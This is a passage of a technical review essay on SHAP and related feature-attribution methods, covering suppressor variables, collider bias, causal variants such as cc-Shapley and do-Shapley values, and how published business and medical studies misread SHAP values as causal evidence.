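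Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, turned this idea into a general requirement that a method give importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome. Later work calls this the statistical association property. They trained classifiers on artificial images in which they knew which pixels were related to the class. Most of the methods they tested, including SHAP, could not reliably distinguish those pixels from suppressors.

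*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. Both versions of SHAP credit the suppressor, as do partial dependence plots, permutation importance and LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one case. A common check on explanations is to remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy. That check would seem to confirm this credit, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse.

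A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero, including one that plots the model's average prediction among cases that have each value of a feature. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the correlations in the data. That can't be enough, because conditional SHAP also uses the correlations and still gives the suppressor a nonzero value.

Additive models let anyone inspect each feature's curve, as Caruana and colleagues did for pneumonia. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that these curves can also reflect suppression. Their method, PatternGAM, rescales each curve by fitting it to the outcome on its own, which flattens a curve that only cancels noise. In a model of hospital deaths, they found one feature that the model used although it was uninformative about mortality, and another that the model used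 in the opposite direction to its association with mortality. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the approach to explanations of single predictions.

The statistical association property is a weak requirement, which ice cream sales meet as a predictor of drownings. If asthmatic patients died less often in the records, PatternGAM would also leave the asthma curve in place, because intensive care would have made that association real.

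### Scoring features one at a time

Martin and Haufe point out that these corrections amount to relating each feature to the outcome separately. This works for breakfast, which gets a score of zero because the probability of diabetes is 0.15 whatever the patient ate. But some features matter only in combination with others.

Let X₁ and X₂ each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let Y = X₁ × X₂. Knowing X₁ alone doesn't help to predict Y, which is still equally likely to be −1 or 1. The same is true of X₂. Both features get a score of zero, although together they determine Y completely. (Martin and Haufe state this example with values of 0 and 1, but then it doesn't work. Knowing that X₁ = 1 raises the average of Y from 0.25 to 0.5, so X₁ has a non-zero score by itself.)

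### Intervening on the other features

Martin and Haufe's alternative is cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley. To score a feature X, the analyst treats the other known features, S, as its context. The contribution of X in that context is

E[Y | X = x, do(S = s)] − E[Y | do(S = s)].

The analyst observes X but sets the context features by intervention. The cc-Shapley value averages these contributions over all contexts, using the usual Shapley weights. It describes the outcome rather than a model's output, but it can be compared directly with conditional SHAP when the model is perfect.

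Suppose someone sets the glucose reading to 130, whatever the patient's blood contains. The reading then contains no information about breakfast or diabetes, so learning about the breakfast leaves the probability of diabetes at 0.15, and breakfast's contribution is zero. To score glucose, we set breakfast. Nothing in the graph affects breakfast, so setting it to 20 gives the same probabilities as observing it at 20, and the glucose score doesn't change.

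| | Ate 20 units | Ate 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of diabetes | 0.994 | 0.0004 |
| Conditional SHAP, breakfast | +0.41 | −0.09 |
| Conditional SHAP, glucose | +0.44 | −0.06 |
| cc-Shapley, breakfast | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley, glucose | +0.44 | −0.06 |

The cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. For the first patient, the gap is 0.84 and the values total 0.44.

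Martin and Haufe prove that a feature's cc-Shapley value is zero whenever every path between it and the outcome is blocked in the causal graph. Intervening on the context features deletes the arrows into them, so holding a collider fixed can't open a path. They conclude that cc-Shapley has the statistical association property, provided that every independence in the data corresponds to blocked paths in the graph.

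The example Y = X₁ × X₂ shows why that condition is necessary. X₁ is independent of Y even though an arrow runs from X₁ to Y. When both features are 1, cc-Shapley gives each of them 0.5. This is sensible, but it breaks the statistical association property. No method can always satisfy that property and also credit features that matter only in combination.

### Tests of cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe first generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features. In each, they compared the coefficient of one feature, X₁, before and after adding another, X₂, as context. When X₂ acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient of X₁ considerably, but intervening on it did not. They didn't supply the causal graphs, because an algorithm can recover them from data when the relations are linear and the noise is not normally distributed.

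Their second simulation shows that collider bias can also reverse the sign for a feature that does affect the outcome. In its equations, a higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. The model's features are BMI, average blood sugar and a glucose reading. BMI and diabetes both raise average blood sugar and affect the glucose reading. Shapley values computed from observed data associate a high BMI with a lower risk of diabetes, because among patients with the same blood sugar, a high BMI is an alternative explanation to diabetes. The cc-Shapley values have the correct sign. They equal the scores BMI would get if it were the only feature, since neither of the other two features affects BMI or diabetes.

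The third test used real measurements of eight proteins and a causal graph from earlier research. The task was to predict the level of a protein called PKA. Considered alone, another protein, PKC, had a slightly positive association with PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the correct scores for these data. Martin and Haufe instead checked whether the scores agreed with the single-feature association, which they had already shown to be an incomplete measure of importance.

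### What cc-Shapley requires

The analyst needs the causal graph and must estimate how each feature depends on its direct causes. The method also assumes no hidden common causes. It currently fits two models for each feature in each context, and 20 features give about ten million combinations of feature and context. Martin and Haufe suggest that approximations might help, but they didn't test any.

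Even with a correct graph, a cc-Shapley value is not a causal effect. Glucose gets +0.44 for the first patient, but altering her reading would not change whether she has diabetes. Martin and Haufe allow such non-causal associations on purpose, because methods that also intervene on the scored feature would give glucose no credit.

For the same reason, cc-Shapley doesn't remove confounding. In the discount example with need recorded, a customer might have a discount but not the need. With no context, observing the discount lowers her expected renewal probability from 0.55 to 0.48. With need set to 0, observing it raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.40. The discount's cc-Shapley value is the average of −0.07 and +0.02, or −0.025, although the discount raises her chance of renewal by ten percentage points.

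### What the model uses

Crediting a suppressor is correct if the question is which features the model uses. Wilming and colleagues, who proposed the association requirement, distinguish features that influence a model's decisions from features that are related to the outcome. They note that most explanation methods target the first kind. Breakfast influences the diabetes model. If a faulty form recorded 60 units of carbohydrate for everyone, the patient who ate 100 would get a predicted probability of 0.21 instead of 0.0004. An engineer who saw a score of zero for breakfast might remove the field.

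However, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a model can "use" a feature in more than one sense. In one of their examples, the best model gives weight to a suppressor, but the model's output is independent of that suppressor. The same is true of breakfast. If the first patient had really eaten 100 units, her glucose reading would have been 32 points higher, at 162, and the model would still have predicted 0.994. Changing the actual breakfast therefore affects neither the prediction nor the diabetes, even though editing the carbohydrate entry alone changes the prediction drastically.

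The difference matters when someone audits a model for discrimination. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker for it differs by sex. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so SHAP credits sex. An auditor might take this as evidence of bias and ask the developer to remove sex from the model. The new model could no longer correct for the difference in normal levels, so its predictions would differ between men and women even though their risk is the same.

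## How often is SHAP read as evidence about the world, and how reliable is that reading?

Misreadings like the auditor's also appear in published research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 77 (42.5%) treated the explanations as evidence about the real outcome, although the explanations describe only the model's predictions. Examples include a paper that used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another that used them to find out what satisfies hotel guests and to advise managers. A third recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

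The rate was much lower in leading journals (9 of 56 papers, or 16.1%) than in the other papers (68 of 125, or 54%). The reviewers searched for papers published between 2017 and January 2026 and stopped when they had 150 that made real use of SHAP or LIME. They then searched the leading journals separately and kept every paper that qualified. This gives the leading journals more weight than they would have in a random sample, so the rate in business research as a whole is probably somewhat higher than 42.5%.

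The figure includes papers that said only that a feature "is associated with" a higher outcome, provided they meant the real outcome. A paper also had to draw managerial insights or recommendations from its explanations, and it was excluded if it warned readers that the explanations applied only to the model. Advice to change a feature makes sense only if the feature affects the outcome, so many of the 77 papers probably relied on a causal reading, although the review does not count them separately.

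### Eighty-one datasets with known answers

To find out how often such conclusions would be right, Wang and colleagues simulated datasets in which they knew the true relationships. Each has 5,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome. A formula turns a case's features into a score, and the outcome is 1 if the score, plus a little noise, is high enough. They varied four properties:

- the number of features (10, 20 or 30)
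- the correlation between one pair of features (0, 0.5 or 1)
- the number of squared terms in the formula (0, 5 or 10)
- the number of interaction terms, which are products of two features (0, 5 or 10)

Every combination appears once, giving 3⁴ = 81 datasets. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of model, kept the most accurate, and compared its explanations with the formula in two ways.

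Direction alignment measures whether a feature's SHAP value moves in the same direction as the formula's output when the feature changes. The researchers took a case, raised or lowered one feature by up to three standard deviations, and recomputed both the SHAP value and the output. The two agree if both rise, both fall, or both hardly change. The score is the share of comparisons that agree.

Checking how a feature's SHAP value changes as the feature changes is a fairer test than reading the sign of a single SHAP value, which can mislead even in a linear model. There, adding δ to feature i changes its marginal SHAP value by βᵢδ, so the direction of the change is right whenever the fitted coefficient has the right sign.

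Strength alignment compares two rankings of the features by the average size of their SHAP values, one computed from the fitted model and one from the true formula. The score is Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6 × Σdⱼ² / (M(M² − 1)),

where dⱼ is the difference between feature j's two ranks and M is the number of features. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Both rankings use SHAP, so the test shows whether an imperfect model gives the same SHAP ranking as a perfect one. It takes for granted that the perfect model's ranking is the right measure of importance.

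On average, both kinds of alignment were high and SHAP did better than LIME, but some datasets scored far lower. SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases. With ten features, a score of 0.5 means that features are typically about three places away from their true rank, compared with four places if the order were random. LIME did worst on direction, where its lowest scores were also about 0.5, no better than chance. Wang and colleagues describe the poorly aligned cases as "a nontrivial subset" without giving a number. Someone with one real dataset can't tell whether it is one of these cases, so the high average gives them little assurance.

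Wang and colleagues trained further models with accuracies between 70% and 90%, and found that SHAP's direction alignment rose by about 0.10 with each five-percentage-point increase in accuracy. They conclude that high accuracy is necessary for alignment but doesn't guarantee it. High accuracy isn't always necessary, though. Their less accurate models were worse because they had less data or poorer settings. When an outcome depends heavily on chance, even a model that matches the true formula exactly will have low accuracy, but its explanations will still be sound.

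### The Rashomon effect

A model's high accuracy doesn't guarantee that its SHAP values are reliable evidence about the world, because very different models can predict equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Wang and colleagues collected the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy, and ranked the features of each model by SHAP. In one extreme case, a dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about a tenth of the number of features, or two places out of 20.

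Of the data properties tested, correlation between features reduced alignment the most. In 27 of the datasets, one feature is an exact copy of another, so it's impossible to tell from the data how much weight each should get. Squared terms and interactions also reduced alignment, while the number of features made almost no difference. Only one pair of features was ever correlated. Real business data often contain many overlapping features, so correlation may well cause more error in practice.

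The paper's results on averaging the explanations of all ten models are inconsistent. According to the main text, averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment, but according to the appendix, it made alignment significantly worse. Serious errors remained in both accounts. Giving SHAP 2,000 background cases instead of 500 made no significant difference.

Disagreement between models is more useful as a warning. Researchers can't measure alignment on real data because they would need the true formula, but they can train several good models and check whether their SHAP rankings agree. Wang and colleagues tested how well this agreement predicts alignment across their datasets. The table gives the correlations for SHAP.

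| | Strength alignment | Direction alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree on SHAP rankings | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Models agree on predictions | 0.09 | 0.34 |

When good models rank the features differently, any one model's ranking is probably unreliable. Researchers learn almost nothing about the ranking by checking whether the models make the same predictions. Neither check is a good guide to the direction of a feature's effect, which matters more to a manager deciding whether to raise or lower that feature.

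### Causes missing from the data

These simulations make SHAP's task easier by letting the model use every feature in the formula, so there are no hidden confounders. Every feature also affects the outcome, which rules out suppressors and other features with no effect. Hidden confounding would add to the errors that Wang and colleagues found.

In the discount-only model, for example, adding a discount to a customer's record lowers the discount's SHAP value, although a real discount would make her more likely to renew, so the direction alignment for the discount is zero. Comparing models would not reveal this error, because every accurate model of these data has it.

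In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) built a medical simulation with a hidden confounder. In their causal graph, high blood pressure, age and diabetes directly cause kidney disease. Smoking causes high blood pressure. Diabetes also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, and age and kidney disease make people more likely to be in hospital.

They trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin as features. Diabetes was not in the data. On 100,000 new patients the model's AUC was 0.80, and its predicted risks matched the observed frequencies well. Its SHAP values gave a poor account of the causes:

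- Insulin came first in importance, although it has no effect on kidney disease. It stood in for diabetes. Taking patients off insulin would not protect their kidneys and would probably harm them.
- Smoking came last, although it is a cause. Its whole effect passes through blood pressure, so once the model has the blood pressure, smoking adds little to the prediction.
- Greater age lowered the predicted risk, although it raises the real one. Older people are in hospital for many reasons, so a younger patient is more likely to be there because of kidney disease.

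Age is a case of collider bias that comes from how patients got into the dataset. The collider is being in hospital, which is true of everyone in the data, so no column records it and an analyst can't fix the bias by removing a feature.

The pattern for age would also hold at a hospital that used the model on similar patients. Carriero and colleagues use this to challenge the idea that doctors can check a model by comparing its explanations with medical knowledge. A doctor who rejected this model because it had age "the wrong way round" would be rejecting accurate predictions. They argue that SHAP describes patterns in the model's training data, and that explaining a disease is a different task that requires causal assumptions. Models that people can read directly, such as regressions, also need causal assumptions to support causal claims. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for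 the mistake of treating every coefficient in a regression table as a causal effect. The necessary assumptions usually hold for at most one of the coefficients.

### The order of events in childhood

SHAP can also be a poor guide when the true rule is complicated, even if the model has learned it almost perfectly. In *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) simulated 100,000 people from birth to their sixteenth birthday, using statistics from a real cohort. The records count three kinds of adversity in each year of life, labelled Loss, SES (socioeconomic status) and Dynamic. Twelve rules determine who becomes ill. Some depend on a person's age when a loss occurs, and others on the repetition, order or spacing of events.

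The researchers trained six models for each rule. They added errors to the training data but left the test data clean, so a model that had learned the rule could be right about everyone in the test data. The data included all the causes of illness, as in Wang and colleagues' simulation.

SHAP worked well for a simple rule that adds up a person's losses and gives most weight to those in the first two years of life. The SHAP plots correctly showed that only losses mattered and that their influence declined with age.

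Under a harder rule, people become ill if a Dynamic event comes before their first Loss event, unless they also have an SES event. The neural network InceptionTime learned this rule almost perfectly, with an average precision of 99.98% (a measure that is high when a model finds most of the ill people and raises few false alarms). Yet for one person who became ill, all of the network's SHAP values for Dynamic events were negative, as if those events had protected him, even though the rule requires one for illness. XGBoost gave some of his Dynamic events positive values and others negative ones, although only the first event mattered. Plots for the whole population were no clearer, because they add up the values over time and lose the order of events.

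Coupland and colleagues judged the explanations by looking at plots and examined only a few people's in detail, so we don't know from their study how often SHAP goes wrong. The study does show that near-perfect prediction isn't enough to make SHAP explanations reliable. SHAP gives each event one number, which makes it hard to express that one event came before another.

### Predictors and risk factors in medical research

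Medical papers often use the term "risk factor" for anything that predicts a disease, and readers can easily take it to mean a cause. For example, *An explainable predictive machine learning model of gangrenous cholecystitis* describes a model trained on 897 patients at one hospital to predict a condition in which part of an inflamed gallbladder's wall dies. The researchers used SHAP, together with importance rankings from other models, to reduce 26 features to seven. One of the seven is a low level of potassium or sodium in the blood on admission. It is a useful predictor because 108 of the 208 patients with gangrene had a low level (51.9%), compared with 85 of the 689 others (12.3%).

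That doesn't mean low potassium damages the gallbladder. The model detects a condition that patients may already have when they arrive, so the low level could be a result of the illness, for example because very sick patients vomit or stop eating. In that case, correcting it would not prevent gangrene. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, add that the association may reflect the severity of the disease, earlier treatment or the timing of the blood test. They call it a "model-associated predictor" and not a risk factor discovered by AI, although their subtitle refers to "advances in risk factor identification". They also misreport the two percentages as 87.7% and 48.1%, which are the shares of patients without the abnormality, assigned to the wrong groups. The study included only patients who had their gallbladder removed, so it could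 also have the kind of selection bias that reversed the effect of age in the kidney example.

Other researchers are less careful. *Multicenter machine learning study for long-term prediction of acute kidney injury* (2026) compares five algorithms for predicting acute kidney injury (AKI) after colon cancer surgery. Its conclusion says that SHAP allowed "transparent identification of key risk factors", among them anaemia, blood loss and the length of the operation, and that these factors "collectively influence AKI development through interconnected mechanisms". Some of them may well do so. Heavy blood loss, for instance, could plausibly starve the kidneys of oxygen. But a long operation may simply be a sign of a difficult case, and SHAP values can't show whether a factor causes kidney injury or only accompanies it.

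Reading SHAP values as causal effects is especially risky when a feature is a treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a systematic review of models for patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that reported some form of explanation, most commonly SHAP or a similar method. Features ranked as important included vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give more of them to sicker patients, so a high dose predicts death even if the drug keeps people alive. The review warns against inferring causes from such rankings, but it doesn't count how many of the 64 studies did so.

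Even a paper that warns against reading SHAP values as causes can make that mistake. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation by Coupland and colleagues to warn that changing a feature with a high SHAP value does not necessarily lower anyone's risk of cancer, because the feature may be a proxy for something that nobody can change. But its introduction cites the same simulation as evidence that SHAP can identify "the top modifiable contributors to cancer risk". The simulation's twelve outcomes were artificial rules about childhood events, and Coupland and colleagues concluded that SHAP often fails to match the causes.

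This evidence covers what researchers write, which may differ from what doctors conclude when they see a SHAP plot beside a patient's predicted risk. Researchers can use causal language loosely while knowing that SHAP values don't establish cause, and doctors can infer a cause even when a chart is carefully worded. Barki and colleagues cite a review of 69 studies of explainable AI for cancer, 87% of which had no rigorous assessment of the explanations. They also cite a meta-analysis of 62 studies of clinical decision support, which found no real-world evaluations of the explanations' usability or clinicians' trust in them.

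## Can causal knowledge be built into SHAP?

Since so many people read SHAP values causally, researchers have tried to change SHAP so that the reading would be justified. A Shapley value depends on the orders in which features enter and on the value function. An analyst who knows how the features affect one another can use that knowledge in either place. The main proposals differ as follows:

| Method | Change to the Shapley formula | What the analyst supplies | What it divides up |
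|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | only some orders count | which features come before which | the prediction |
| Causal Shapley values | setting a feature changes the features it affects | the order, and where hidden common causes lie | the prediction |
| Shapley Flow | arrows get the credit, not features | a causal graph | the prediction |
| Do-Shapley values | the expected outcome replaces the prediction | a causal graph that makes the effects computable | the outcome |

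### Restricting the order

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry axiom. They argue that if one of two equally informative features causes the other, an analyst may want to give the cause all the credit. Their method uses the value function from conditional SHAP but averages only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, which get credit only for what they add. An analyst who prefers explanations in terms of immediate causes can put the effects first instead.

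The method can work with very limited causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. It accounted for about 3% of the network's accuracy, which they consider significant because 76% of people are in the same income group. However, the averages behind this figure still compare men and women in the records, so they don't show what would happen under an intervention.

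### Intervening on the real features

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep every order and change the value function to

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Here "do" means setting the real features, which changes the features they affect but not their causes. Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into a direct part, which is the change in the prediction if the remaining features don't change in response, and an indirect part, which comes from the changes in those features.

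A chain shows the difference. Suppose tutoring (X) helps pupils only by leading them to do more homework (M), which raises their test score (Y):

- M := X + noise
- Y := 2M + noise

The average pupil has 3 hours of tutoring and does 3 hours of homework. A perfect model is f(X, M) = 2M, and its average prediction is 6. One pupil has 5 hours of tutoring and does 6 hours of homework, so the model predicts 12. Each method has to divide the gap of 6 points.

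The value function is 6 if we know nothing about the pupil and 12 once we know the homework. The methods differ when we know only the tutoring:

- Marginal SHAP draws the homework from all pupils, which gives 6.
- Conditional SHAP draws it from pupils with 5 hours of tutoring, which gives 10.
- Causal Shapley values set the tutoring to 5 hours and let the homework respond, which also gives 10.

Under the conditional and causal versions, tutoring adds 4 if it enters first and nothing if it enters after homework. Averaging the two orders gives tutoring 2 and leaves 4 for homework. The causal version treats all of tutoring's share as indirect and all of homework's as direct. Asymmetric Shapley values use only the order in which tutoring enters first, so tutoring gets 4 and homework gets 2.

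The same records could also arise in other ways. Teachers might offer tutoring to pupils who already do a lot of homework, or ambitious parents might pay for tutoring and supervise homework. In either case, giving a pupil more tutoring would not change how much homework the pupil does. The table gives tutoring's share first, then homework's.

| Method | Tutoring raises homework | Homework leads to tutoring | Parents cause both |
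|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 + 6 | 0 + 6 | 0 + 6 |
| Conditional SHAP | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Asymmetric | 4 + 2 | 0 + 6 | 2 + 4 |
| Causal | 2 + 4 | 0 + 6 | 0 + 6 |

Only the causal version credits tutoring when tutoring affects homework and not otherwise. The asymmetric version goes wrong when parents cause both tutoring and homework, because neither feature comes first in the causal order and the method then reduces to conditional SHAP.

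A causal Shapley value doesn't measure the size of an effect. Raising tutoring from 3 hours to 5 raises the expected score by 4 points, but tutoring's causal Shapley value is 2, because half of the orders fix the homework first. The asymmetric value happens to equal the full effect here, but asymmetric values can change abruptly when an analyst adds an arrow to the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present. For a case with neither feature, each feature's value is −0.25. If the analyst draws an arrow from one feature to the other, the asymmetric values change to 0 and −0.5, even if the first feature has no effect on the second, while the causal values stay the same.

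Heskes and colleagues also explained a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Marginal SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and causal values divided the credit between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal version more natural, but didn't test this on users. They also cite theories that people mainly blame the root cause in a chain of events, which would favour the asymmetric version.

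Analysts can compute causal Shapley values without a complete causal graph. They can sort the features into groups in causal order, then state for each group whether its features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. The software package *shapr* (2025) takes this information as input. If all the features form one group, causal Shapley values equal marginal SHAP values when the correlations come from a hidden common cause, and conditional SHAP values when the features influence one another.

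*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) mentions another approach, Shapley Flow, which assigns credit to the arrows of the graph instead of dividing it between tutoring and homework. In the tutoring chain, 4 points would pass along the arrow from tutoring to homework, and 2 would come from whatever else determines homework. All 6 would then pass along the arrow from homework to the prediction.

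### The prediction and the outcome

Causal Shapley values describe how a model's prediction would respond if someone changed the real features, which may differ from how the outcome would respond. In the discount-only model, the causal Shapley value of a customer's discount is −0.07, the same as its marginal SHAP value, although discounts make customers more likely to renew. Knowing the whole causal graph would not change this figure, because f already reflects the confounding.

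Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the prediction with the outcome itself:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

The same customer's discount now gets 0.60 − 0.55 = +0.05, which has the right sign. It is half the causal effect because, like a SHAP value, it compares her with the average customer.

For this, the effect must be identified, meaning that the causal graph and the distribution of the records together determine it. If the company hasn't recorded need, the do-Shapley value of the discount is not identified, because a hidden cause of unknown strength could account for any part of the association. Hidden causes are acceptable only if the effects are still identified.

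Even identified values are laborious to compute. Jung and colleagues' approach derives a formula for each set of features, of which there are 2ᴷ for K features, and fits models for the terms in each formula. Parafita and colleagues train a single structural causal model that follows the assumed graph, then simulate every intervention in it. The trained equations may differ from the real ones. But if the graph is correct and an effect is identified, any model that follows the graph and reproduces the distribution of the data gives the same effect as the real equations. This guarantee assumes unlimited data.

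*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work further by skipping redundant interventions. In the tutoring chain, once someone has set the homework, also setting the tutoring makes no difference to the score. A chain of ten features has 1,024 sets but only 11 distinct values, though in less favourable graphs nearly every set has its own value. Witter and colleagues also prove that if the effect of each single feature is identified, the effect of every set is too, so an analyst with ten features needs to check only ten effects.

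They treat do-Shapley values and causal Shapley values as the same thing, but the two have opposite signs in the discount example. They also say the method isolates a feature's total causal effect. In the tutoring chain, though, tutoring's do-Shapley value is 2, while its total effect is 4.

### Credit for a feature with no effect

Martin and Haufe tested these methods on their diabetes example, in which breakfast affects the glucose reading but not the disease. Causal Shapley values still credited breakfast. For the patient with a reading of 130 who ate 20 units of carbohydrate, the calculation is:

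- If breakfast enters first, the glucose reading responds to it, and the expected prediction stays at 0.15. Breakfast adds nothing.
- If glucose enters first, someone sets the reading to 130 for patients with breakfasts of every size. The average prediction is then about 0.38. Adding her breakfast raises it to 0.994, a gain of 0.61.

The average is about +0.31. For the patient with the same reading who ate 100 units, it is −0.19. Martin and Haufe call this credit false. It reflects the model's use of the breakfast entry, but it comes entirely from imagining that someone holds a patient's glucose reading fixed while changing her breakfast. Actually changing her breakfast does not change the prediction.

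Do-Shapley values give both breakfast and glucose zero, since neither affects diabetes. That would be right for choosing a treatment but useless for explaining a diagnosis. Asymmetric values do better, with 0 for breakfast and +0.84 for the first patient's glucose. Martin and Haufe object that asymmetric values treat causes and symptoms inconsistently. Suppose an infection causes a fever, which causes sweating. Fever has to enter before sweating. Sweating then adds nothing, so it gets no credit. Tutoring is also one step removed from the outcome, but it gets credit because it comes before homework. Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley, doesn't have this inconsistency.

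### Learning the graph from data

All of these methods rely on the analyst's causal knowledge. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to obtain the graph from the data instead. Their method has four steps:

1. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line if a statistical test finds the pair independent given some of the other variables, and then turns as many of the remaining lines into arrows as it can.
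2. Several graphs may fit the data equally well. The IDA algorithm uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow in each graph, and the method averages the results. A feature's total effect is the product of the strengths along each path to the outcome, summed over all paths.
3. The method computes Shapley values with an interventional value function. It draws each missing feature from a normal distribution centred on a linear prediction from its causes, or from its overall distribution if it has none.
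4. It multiplies each value by the feature's share of the absolute total effects. It then rescales all the values so that they add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.

Because of step 4, a feature with no path to the outcome in the learned graph always gets a value of zero. In one test, smoking and stress raised both the risk of lung cancer and the amount of coffee people drank, while coffee had no effect on the risk. KernelSHAP gave coffee 1.95 and smoking 3.24, while Causal SHAP gave coffee 0. For smoking and stress, Causal SHAP also came closest of six methods to the reference values, which were SHAP values from a model without coffee.

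This test suits the method well because the equations are linear, the noise is normally distributed, and there are no hidden variables. The zero for coffee also has the same drawback as a zero for breakfast, since an engineer can't tell from it how heavily the model relies on coffee.

As the formulas are written, the weights in step 4 also make the results depend on units. In the tutoring chain, Causal SHAP gives tutoring 2 and homework 4 if both are in hours. If tutoring is in minutes instead, its effect per unit is 60 times smaller, and the values become 0.05 and 5.95. An analyst could avoid this by first putting all the features on a common scale.

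Ng and colleagues also state that their final values keep SHAP's consistency property, but the rescaling breaks it. Suppose a model adds up contributions from two independent features, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the contributions are 1 and 3, the first feature's final value is 3.0. If the second contribution falls to 1, the first feature's final value drops to 1.8, even though its contribution is still 1.

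The tests on medical data are inconclusive. Ng and colleagues added features to a random forest in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, the AUC was 0.859 with Causal SHAP's ranking and 0.855 with KernelSHAP's. For colorectal cancer, the figures were 0.627 and 0.626. The results varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these differences mean little. Any feature that predicts well also does well on this test, whether or not it is a cause.

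Ng and colleagues assume that no hidden variables influence the data, and they plan to replace the PC algorithm with one that allows for them. If the PC algorithm were run on the discount records without the need variable, it would find that discounts and renewals are dependent. If the analyst specified that discounts come first, the regression would give the arrow from discounts to renewals a strength of −0.14.

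### Which step led to the decision

Some explanations depend on how a decision was made, which a graph of the features may not show. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit scores of men only. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. The bank never checked her credit, so it played no part in the decision, but SHAP divides the responsibility roughly equally between her gender and her credit. Causal Shapley values give the same split if gender and credit don't affect each other.

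A different bank might check credit first and gender second. It would accept and reject the same people, but Alice's credit would be the reason for her rejection. No method that uses only f and the relations among the features can distinguish the two banks.

Urbaniak and colleagues draw on the theory of actual causality, in which a possible cause is tested by changing it while holding some of the facts fixed. Alice did not fail a credit check. If that fact is held fixed and she had been a man, she would have received the loan, so her gender was the cause. Their method, probabilistic causal impact, turns this test into a score by averaging over many random choices of which facts to hold fixed and which alternative values to try. It needs a complete probabilistic causal model of the process, which is more than causal Shapley values require. The analyst also has to choose how likely each fact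 is to be held fixed, and this choice affects the scores. With no facts held fixed, the method ranks Alice's credit above her gender.

### Does an explanation need a causal model of the world?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explaining AI is a causal problem throughout. He poses six questions, including what factors generate the data, how a model turns inputs into outputs, and why a decision would have differed with another input. He defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches the prediction of the true structural causal model. He then offers two theorems, which state that the true model is enough to answer all six questions and that any other model gets at least one wrong.

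Sufficiency follows almost directly from the definition, since a correct answer is whatever the true model gives. The other theorem assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. A wrong model must then get at least one of them wrong, so the theorem adds little to the assumption.

The assumption does not always hold, either. If we replace U₃ with 1 − U₃ in the program for the discount example, the equation changes, but every prediction, intervention and counterfactual about customers stays the same. The two models give different answers only if the question about underlying factors requires the noise terms themselves to match.

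The theorem also covers the six questions jointly, so it doesn't show that any one of them requires the full causal model. A company can learn the average effect of a discount from a randomised experiment without knowing why customers renew.

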